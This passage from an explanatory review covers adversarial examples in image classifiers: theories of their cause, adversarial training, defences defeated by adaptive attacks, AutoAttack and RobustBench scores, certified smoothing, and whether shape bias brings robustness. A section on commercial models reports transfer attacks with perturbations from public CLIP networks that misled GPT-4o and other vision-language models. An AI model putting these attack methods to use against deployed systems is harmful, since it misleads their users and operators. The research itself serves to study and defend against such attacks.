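Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to such perturbations. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then restore them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since rarer features can share directions with less interference. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable. The effect also ran in the other direction, since adversarial training reduced superposition. But the amount of superposition didn't fully explain vulnerability, which dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarially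 trained networks were also often more robust than their superposition would predict.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They took ResNet-18s that others had adversarially trained with different budgets, and used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's responses from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the responses of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say that they can't think of another explanation. But the robust networks' responses may vary in fewer directions, which could make them easier to rebuild even if superposition were the same.

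*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also finds that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in artificial settings. It attributes the transfer of attacks between networks to the similar overlaps that networks develop when trained on similar data. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the analysis of deep networks measures correlations between attacks and overlaps, and does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

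### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations can be true together. Near-linearity explains how many tiny changes add up, and a tilted boundary describes the same sensitivity geometrically. Non-robust features explain why networks become sensitive in particular directions and why different networks share those directions. Adversarial bugs may account for the remaining perturbations, which exploit one network's peculiarities. Any of these could cause the wide spread of the images that a network confidently classifies as "cat".

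The stronger versions of the non-robust feature and superposition explanations conflict. If non-robust features are the main cause, a network trained for accuracy will be vulnerable as long as the data contain faint but useful patterns, however many units it has. If superposition is the main cause, a network with enough room for every feature should be robust even when trained on the same data. The relabelling experiment can't decide between them, because superposition may also explain its result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation towards "dog" activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from this mixture.

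Researchers could use artificial images, in which they would know every pattern, to test whether non-robust features or superposition is the main cause. They would make two sets of images, identical except that one contains a faint pattern that predicts the category. On each set, they would train narrow networks, in which features have to share directions, and wide networks, after checking that the features in the wide ones are separate. If non-robust features are the main cause, networks should be vulnerable only when the faint pattern is present. If superposition is the main cause, only the narrow networks should be vulnerable. If near-linearity in a high-dimensional space is enough, networks should be vulnerable in all four combinations.

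This is harder to test with real photographs, because Gorton and Lewis know of no way to control superposition in full-sized networks. The claim about dimension may be easier to test. Researchers could train a network to reduce the spread of the images it confidently assigns to each category, without using adversarial examples, and then attack it.

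## Can classifiers be made to resist them, and how do current models fare?

The defence that has held up best is to train a network on adversarial examples. This works whichever explanation of those examples is right, and it has made networks much harder to fool. But it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and even the best networks still misclassify many slightly altered images.

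### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each training image, not just on the original. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the problem in this form:

min over θ of Σᵢ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + r), yᵢ), with the maximum over all r such that ‖r‖ ≤ ε

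Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for a training image, yᵢ for its label and r for the perturbation. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the trainer's. Neither can be solved exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between them:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Perturb each image within the budget, usually by several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), to raise the loss of the current network.
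3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping their true labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch and new perturbations.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a 95% probability of "cat", but the worst perturbation found lowers this to 10%. Ordinary training would hardly change the weights, because the loss on the original photograph is only 0.05, whereas adversarial training would change them much more, because it uses the perturbed image, on which the loss is 2.3. New perturbations have to be found each time the weights change, because the change also affects which perturbations raise the loss most.

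Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so with ten steps per image, training takes about eleven times as long. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by training mostly on images 112 pixels wide with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. For one ViT, using the smaller images cut computation by three quarters but lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and accuracy under attack by 2.0 points. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled the computation without improving robustness.

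A network trained only against one-step attacks can learn to bend its loss near each training image so that a single step goes in a poor direction, while a more careful search still finds a damaging perturbation. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a possible example. Its largest transformer did slightly better than a medium-sized one against ten-step PGD (52.2% to 51.5%), but worse against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks (43.8% to 45.2%). Training the largest transformer with two-step attacks raised its AutoAttack score to 47.6%.

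### Defences that only looked strong

Salvatore and colleagues point out that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Many published defences turned out to stop little besides the attacks tested in their original papers.

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives the image. Changing a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect, because both become 96. The gradient is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient fails. But the network is as sensitive as before, and raising a value from 111 to 113 now raises the rounded value from 96 to 128.

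In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients", in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Steps like rounding can cause it, as can randomness, which changes the gradient each time, and very long computations, which can make the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, for example by replacing the gradient of the rounding step with that of a smooth function. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

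Researchers then began to call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. But in 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, all of which their inventors had tried to test adaptively.

How well image compression works as a defence also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it can remove a perturbation that is already in the image, but not one the attacker adds afterwards. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-step attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 23.4% without compression, and to 8.5% when the images were compressed before the attack. Some of the extra loss may come from the compression itself, since it also degrades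 unperturbed images.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers could compare defences without designing a new attack for each. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, and a third searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries changes without using gradients, so obfuscating gradients doesn't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

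In a small demonstration in the RobustBench documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attack an adversarially trained network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy is 58% under ordinary PGD, 54% after the first of AutoAttack's attacks and 52% after the second. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a score means little without the name of the attack. According to the abstract of the *RobustBench* paper, AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures from the original publications.

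RobustBench accepts only defences that AutoAttack can test fairly. The defended network must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output every time for the same image, and not run an optimisation of its own while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules, unless they have a mathematical guarantee, often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

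The ranking also includes results from stronger, specially designed attacks, which have lowered several scores. One defence changes the step after each layer so that only the most active units pass on a value. A network with this defence classified 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, but 7.4% after RobustBench added more attack attempts. An adaptive attack on another network with the same defence left only 0.16% correct. A third network's score fell from 71.3% to 64.2% under perturbations computed on the simpler network from which it was built. Scores for adversarially trained networks have been more stable. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under PGD with 20 steps, and its AutoAttack score is 44.0%.

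### How robust are the best networks?

CIFAR-10 networks are usually tested with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and ImageNet networks with one of 4/255. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list was a very large CNN by Bartoldson and colleagues from 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues later reported a slightly higher score for a ViT that was not on the list. The top ImageNet network on RobustBench was a Swin-L, a large Swin transformer.

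| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
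| ImageNet, best Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Under attack, the top networks on both lists therefore still correctly classify a little over three quarters of the images they normally get right, whereas an ordinary network gets none of them right.

Wang and colleagues did better on ImageNet with a still larger network, a ViT with a billion weights. They adversarially trained it on about a billion images from the internet, using captions instead of category labels. It classified 71.0% of RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet test images correctly under AutoAttack. It also beat earlier networks of its kind by about 13 to 14 percentage points under two other measures of distance, although its training used only L∞ perturbations.

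Small differences between such scores can be due to the choice of test images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robust Swin-L scored 79.7% on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 62.3% under AutoAttack. RobustBench, which uses 5,000 images, reports 78.9% and 59.6% for the same network. With 1,000 images, the robust score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone, so the two results are compatible.

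Much of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 has come from adding images made by image generators to the training data. Wu and colleagues found that a smaller ViT kept 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained on only the 50,000 real images, and 73.8% when nine tenths of its training images were generated. Their best network needed 10,000 training epochs, compared with the 74 that Simonyan and Zisserman used to train VGG on ImageNet.

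In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far robust accuracy could rise. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on generated data of varying amount and quality, then fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from these three factors. The formulas predict that it will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Getting well beyond 74% through larger networks and more data alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

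They also showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would level off near 90% too. Some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object. A change of 8 levels can matter in a blurry picture of 32 × 32 pixels, so the standard budget isn't strictly imperceptible and 100% is the wrong target for this test. However, the human study was small, and the predicted ceiling for networks comes from extrapolating far beyond anything the researchers trained. Even if both estimates are right, people are about 16 points ahead of the best network on this test.

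Resistance to small, deliberate changes also doesn't guarantee resistance to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with dense artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog was an unfavourable case for adversarial training, but the training helped on average across the kinds of image damage they considered.

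### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* describes an artificial task with two categories, y = 1 and y = −1. One feature of each image equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and small perturbations can't reverse it. Each of the many other features is noisy, with an average of ηy, where η is small.

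A classifier can become almost perfect by averaging the weak features. If there are 10,000 of them, each with a spread of 1 and an η of 0.03, their average has a spread of only 0.01. The signal is then three times the noise, so the average has the right sign for 99.9% of images. But an attacker who may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other category.

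Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.9. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a δ of 0.01, so its robust accuracy can be at most 9%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 90% accuracy with or without an attack. In this task, any classifier with more than 90% ordinary accuracy must rely on features that the attacker can reverse, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features.

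How much accuracy real networks lose depends on what they are compared with. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table below shows the average difference in accuracy on unperturbed images. The third column includes comparisons with a related design where no published figure existed for the exact design, and the last column excludes them.

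| Test | Robust networks | Loss, same or related design | Loss, same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

Bunzel also reports much larger accuracy gaps, such as 17.9 points on ImageNet, between robust networks and the best ordinary network of any kind. These gaps overstate how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks also differ in design and often have much more training data. Even the comparisons in the table include networks trained in different ways.

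*A Light Recipe* offers a closer comparison because it trained the same three transformers on ImageNet with and without adversarial examples. The models trained without them reached accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained versions at 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8%, about 8 to 9 points lower.

Some methods let the trainer choose the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. TRADES, which Wu and colleagues used, penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and the perturbed image, and a number β sets the weight of this penalty. When they raised β from 2 to 6, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 71%.

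The proof by Tsipras and colleagues applies when robust features alone can't identify every image. People recognise most photographs without using invisible patterns, so robust features are probably almost enough to identify photographs. If so, much of the present loss of accuracy comes from the limits of networks and training methods, and it could shrink further. The CIFAR-10 results support this, since the best robust networks are now about as accurate on ordinary images as RobustBench's ordinary network. But the comparison is unequal, because the robust networks are larger and were trained on millions of extra images.

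### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Certified defences provide a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the classifier's answer, rather than relying on attacks to test it. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and has an ordinary classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. The noise for each pixel value comes from a bell curve with spread σ. If the classifier labels at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies with the leading category, and at most a share p_B with any other, then the smoothed answer can't change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

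R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale, 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat" and no other category gets more than 10%. Then

R = (0.25 / 2) · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

The proof works because a small perturbation only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, the "cat" region lies entirely on one side of a flat boundary and the perturbation pushes the cloud straight towards the other side. After a shift of length r, the share of cats is still at least

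Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r / σ)

With the numbers above, this falls to one half when r reaches 0.32. For any smaller shift, "cat" is still the majority answer, regardless of how the underlying network behaves.

The shares are estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is useful only if the answer was right. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification.

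These percentages are not comparable with the AutoAttack scores. A radius of 0.32 permits a change of about 82 levels in a single pixel value, but only about a fifth of a level if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values. The usual ImageNet budget allows 4 levels everywhere, which amounts to an L2 norm of

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1

Certifying that radius with the same shares of labels would require a σ of almost 5, and noise that strong would hide the photograph.

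Other methods prove robustness within an L∞ budget by tracking how far each layer's values could move. For one small CIFAR-10 network of this type on RobustBench, the proof covers 32.2% of the test images at 8/255, nearly all of the 32.6% that the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack. But it classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly, far fewer than networks whose robustness has only been tested with attacks.

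### CLIP and commercial models

The networks on these lists are mostly research models. Models in wide use often contain an image network like CLIP. Training on captions instead of categories did not make CLIP robust. Salvatore and colleagues note that earlier work had found adversarial examples for it. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues showed in *Robust CLIP* (2024) that changes of at most 2 levels reduced CLIP's accuracy to almost nothing when the attacker knew its weights.

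As a partial remedy, they continued CLIP's training so that its output for a perturbed image stayed close to the original CLIP's output for the unperturbed one. The resulting network could replace CLIP in vision-language models such as LLaVA without further training of the language model. It made these models much harder to manipulate with small perturbations but somewhat reduced their ordinary performance. The billion-weight ViT of Wang and colleagues is further evidence that networks trained on captions can become fairly robust.

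Outsiders cannot access a commercial model's gradients, but they can test whether perturbations computed on public networks transfer to it. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues did this with several public CLIP-type networks, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. They counted the attack as successful when the model described a different picture from the one a person would see. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, but much less often on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

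The budget of 16 levels was four times the one in the ImageNet ranking, and people may notice some noise at that size. Another language model judged whether the descriptions matched the chosen picture, so "success" here is a looser standard than assigning the wrong category. Keeping the weights secret still did not protect these models, just as it had not protected the older online services. The results are weaker evidence about the models that have since replaced them. The lower success rate against Claude is also weak evidence of robustness, since the public networks may have resembled it less.

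### Patches and attacks outside research

Visible changes are easier to use in the physical world because they can be much stronger. In 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues printed a patch that made classifiers answer "toaster" when it lay beside other objects. In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier, a research network rather than a car's own system, misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames. People who evade image classifiers for gain seem to use simpler methods. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found crude tricks such as altered company logos. This is evidence that attackers outside research fool image classifiers, but not that they use imperceptible perturbations.

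## Are classifiers that rely on shape harder to fool?

The MNIST digits give a first reason to doubt that making a network rely on shape instead of texture would also stop adversarial examples. The digits are plain white strokes with hardly any texture, so a digit classifier has little except shape to go by, yet small designed changes still fool digit classifiers. The two problems may seem related because texture consists largely of fine detail and the perturbations that fool networks often look like fine noise.

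The inference also depends on treating two kinds of robustness as the same. Distortions such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast are not tailored to any network, whereas an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation to fool a particular one. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of noise and still fail under attack.

### Stylised training and distortions

Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the texture of a random painting, and then tested it on distorted images from 16 broad categories. Although it had not trained on any of the distortions, it was more accurate than the ordinary network on nearly all of them, including random noise and low contrast, but not on blur. The researchers suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. A network that prefers shape can therefore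 still depend on fine detail, because sharp outlines are fine detail too.

They also report results for all 1,000 categories on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of distortion to ImageNet's test photographs. The table gives each network's error as a percentage of AlexNet's error on the same images, so lower is better.

| Distortion | Trained on photographs | Trained on stylised images | Trained on both |
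|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Low contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |

The network trained only on stylised images did no better on average than the ordinary one, despite its much stronger shape bias. This is probably partly because it was less accurate on undistorted photographs. Training on both stylised and ordinary images helped with 13 of the 15 distortions.

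Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gains to shape, because noise or rain easily disturbs a texture but leaves an object's outline fairly stable. However, stylised training both makes texture useless and shows the network a much greater variety of images, and either could explain the gains. Geirhos and colleagues did not test the networks on adversarial examples.

### Shape without style

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They used 20 ImageNet categories and trained some ResNet-18 networks on edge maps, which are white line drawings that another network extracts from the photographs. Edge maps remove texture without adding any variety of style. Other networks trained on edge maps altered by style transfer, or on an equal blend of an altered edge map and the original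 photograph.

Every network except the one trained only on photographs was trained in two stages, first on the altered images and then on altered images and ordinary photographs together. In the second stage, Mummadi and colleagues also randomised the mean and spread of the filter responses to the photographs, which discourages a network from using texture. All the networks classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly, so differences in that accuracy can't explain the results below. The shape and texture answers are for 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from them with the usual formula.

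| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blend of stylised edges and photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

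The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network but was slightly less accurate on distorted images. The blend was the most robust network, yet it gave fewer shape answers than any other network with altered training. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the networks robust and that the shape bias is a by-product.

They call the edge-map network more shape-biased than the stylised one because it gave more shape answers, 46 against 34. The standard ratio ranks the stylised network higher, since that network gave almost no texture answers. Their conclusion still holds under the ratio, by which the most robust network had a shape bias of 63% and the least robust had 75%. The edge-map network also lost more accuracy when they shuffled the pieces of an image, which supports their view that it depended more on shape.

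The pattern held with 200 categories. The network trained on edge maps and then on stylised photographs gave 337 shape answers on 880 images, compared with 273 for the network trained on stylised photographs alone, but it was less accurate on distorted images (47.7% compared with 52.4%). Three other CNN designs gave similar results. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

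A further experiment suggests that shape bias and robustness both depend partly on how much weight a network gives to features it already has. Mummadi and colleagues froze all the filters of the network trained on photographs and adjusted only the scale and shift that follow each layer's normalisation. Adjusting these on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43% to 77%. Adjusting them on stylised images raised the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130. Each adjusted network was tested on the kind of distortion used to adjust it, so these gains aren't evidence of general robustness.

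### Does shape bias predict robustness?

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Earlier comparisons had often mixed network designs, so a correlation between shape bias and robustness might have been an effect of design. Some of the 48 networks were trained on stylised images, so the study also provides an adversarial test that the original experiments lacked, though it covers many other kinds of training too.

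Gavrikov and Keuper attacked the networks using PGD with 40 steps and a budget of half a level (0.5/255). They chose such a small budget because a larger one would leave almost no differences to compare among networks without adversarial training. They give a step size of 2/255, four times the budget, so every step pushes each pixel value to one end of its permitted range. A search with smaller steps might have fooled more networks.

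The only consistent pattern across all 48 networks was that those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy under attack or on distorted images. It correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylised photographs, as expected, since these images lack the usual textures. These tests also favour the networks trained on stylised images, because they include similar images.

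This is the best available evidence against the idea that relying on shape makes classifiers harder to fool, but finding no correlation among a few dozen networks can't rule out a small effect. Most of these networks were easy to fool, which leaves little variation in robustness for shape bias to explain.

### From robustness to shape

Conversely, a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations should rely more on shape, because it can no longer rely on patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. Gavrikov and Keuper cite earlier findings that adversarially trained networks have a higher shape bias. They also tested a series of networks that differ only in the L2 budget used in adversarial training. As the budget increased from zero through the smaller values in the series, accuracy under attack rose from 18.9% to 64.3%, and accuracy on stylised photographs, where texture is misleading,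 rose from 34.4% to 43.9%. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, which tests ordinary distortions, hardly moved from about 41%.

Even among these networks, accuracy under attack was highest at a shape bias of about 50% and lower on either side. The training budget is probably the reason. Networks trained with the largest budgets lose so much accuracy on ordinary photographs that they also do worse under a mild attack, whatever cue they rely on.

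Whether robust networks appear to rely more on shape also depends on the test. Kim and colleagues found this link with the cue-conflict images but not with REFINED-BIAS. The cue-conflict score may have risen because adversarial training made networks worse at using fine texture, without making them better at recognising shapes.

### Coarse detail is not the same as shape

Filtering images by spatial frequency tests more directly what robust networks use. Low frequencies are the broad wave patterns in an image, and high frequencies are the fine ones. Gavrikov and Keuper kept only the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the frequencies in each test image and measured how much of its accuracy each network retained, averaged over the four settings. Networks that retained more were also harder to fool. The networks with the highest accuracy under attack could all recognise practically nothing from high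 frequencies alone.

Networks with a stronger shape bias often rely more on low frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.66), but not always. The network trained on stylised images retained 56% of its accuracy on the low frequencies, while the ordinary ResNet-50, which has a far lower shape bias, retained 63%. Stylised training made the network prefer shape but left it slightly more dependent on fine detail, which is consistent with its difficulty with blur. Gavrikov and Keuper report from earlier work that attacks on ImageNet networks mostly exploit high frequencies. If so, there is little reason to expect this kind of shape bias to help against them.

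Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), whose study Gavrikov and Keuper summarise and partly repeat, added noise to one band of frequencies at a time to see where it disrupted recognition. People relied on a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest, rather than simply on the lowest frequencies. The band for networks was considerably wider, so noise disrupted them at frequencies where it didn't disrupt people. The band's properties correlated strongly with shape bias and, among adversarially trained networks, with robustness. But adversarial training made the band even wider, and so less like people's, although it made networks' answers to cue-conflict images more like people's.

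Some of these correlations look fragile. The original test used about 30 photographs per condition and counted a band as critical when accuracy fell below 50%. That threshold is a poor one for adversarially trained networks, which do badly on the test's low-contrast images even without noise. Gavrikov and Keuper used all 50,000 validation images and compared each network with its own accuracy before noise. They found no correlation between the centre of the band and any kind of robustness. Narrower bands went with better results on most tests but with lower adversarial robustness.

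### Training on an infant's view

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent case for a connection between relying on shape and being harder to fool. Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, and their sight improves over years. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of this development from birth to the age of 25 and altered training images to match. Each pass through the data represented one, two or four months of life. Early images are blurred, almost grey and missing faint patterns, and later ones gradually approach ordinary photographs.

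To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, a program splits each image into its wave patterns and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t / λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity at age t (in months) as a fraction of its adult value, and β and λ are constants. In the version that balances shape bias and accuracy, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. For a child under 150 months with half of adult contrast sensitivity, the program deletes every wave with less than 1/20,000 of the strongest wave's power. In adulthood C is 1, so the threshold is zero and the program deletes nothing.

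Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 34%. Networks trained with the three versions of the infant training scored 70%, 83% and 90%, and the first was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on normal photographs (65.0% against 63.0%). The shape-bias scores are medians over the 16 categories, which can differ from the usual pooled score. Contrast mattered most, raising shape bias to 73% on its own, compared with 41% for blur alone.

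The high score seems to reflect some use of global shape. One test used pictures of scenes whose parts together form a hidden object, such as a market arranged like a cat. The most shape-biased version identified the object in 36.2% of images, compared with 14.3% for a network trained on stylised images and 8.7% for the ordinary network.

The trained networks were also much more accurate on distorted images. At high severity, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather. Its training on heavily blurred images partly explains its advantage with blur, but can't explain the gains with noise.

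The evidence on adversarial robustness is more limited. Lu and colleagues used PGD attacks but not AutoAttack. Under the strongest PGD attack they tried, accuracy was 39% for the balanced version and 11% for the ordinary network. That attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on the 0–1 scale, about a quarter of one level, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image file to store. The usual limit for ImageNet is about 16 times as large. Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to "black-box attacks", but these added random noise without searching for a weakness, so that result is evidence about distortions.

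They present their method as a competitive alternative to adversarial training, which took 4.62 times as long. They compared it with networks trained with PGD at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. Those networks did well against attacks that use gradients, where the infant training had no advantage. The infant training did better on shape bias, most natural distortions and random noise, with about twice the accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise. It is therefore a promising way to handle distortions, but not yet a substitute for adversarial training against an attacker.

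Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, obtained a similar combination with a different method. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it captures edges more reliably than surfaces. They trained an ordinary ResNet-34 on photographs, both to give the correct labels and to reproduce the probabilities of a network trained on event-camera recordings of the same photographs. Shape bias rose substantially, and accuracy under PGD was higher than a normally trained network's at budgets up to 1/255. Networks given similar training with colour-stripped images improved less, so the loss of colour alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, ordinary accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Kihara and colleagues expressly limit their claim to these small budgets and, like Lu and colleagues, did not use AutoAttack.

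### One weakness or two?

Stylised training gives networks a strong shape bias, but the comparison of 48 networks gives no sign that it also makes them adversarially robust. This suggests that a preference for texture is not what makes networks easy to fool. Shape bias and robustness are probably still related, because adversarial training, the infant diet and the event camera all changed both in the same direction.

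Texture bias and adversarial vulnerability are most plausibly separate weaknesses that some kinds of training reduce together. Those three methods all discourage a network from relying on faint patterns. Adversarial training lets an attacker reverse these patterns, and the infant diet deletes them early in training. Faint patterns carry much of an object's texture and probably many of its non-robust features, so relying on them less reduces both weaknesses. Stylised training only makes texture misleading. It leaves sharp, fine detail in place, which a network can still use to find outlines.

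This explanation is still a conjecture, because each of these methods changes many things about a network at once. To test it, researchers could train networks to the same accuracy on unaltered images, vary their shape bias and reliance on faint detail independently, and attack them all with AutoAttack at 4/255. If the conjecture is right, networks that rely less on faint detail would be more robust, and shape bias would make little further difference.

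## Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

An adversarial perturbation towards "dog" could slightly influence someone who still sees a cat. Nobody can compute gradients for a human brain, so researchers compute perturbations on networks and test whether they transfer to people. People do misread some attacked CIFAR-10 images, but the originals are tiny and blurry, so larger photographs are a better test.

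### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people. The researchers took ten ImageNet CNNs, gave some of them an extra layer that blurs the outer parts of an image roughly as the eye does, and computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. In each session, participants saw photographs from one pair of categories, such as cats and dogs. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and participants pressed one of two buttons to identify it.

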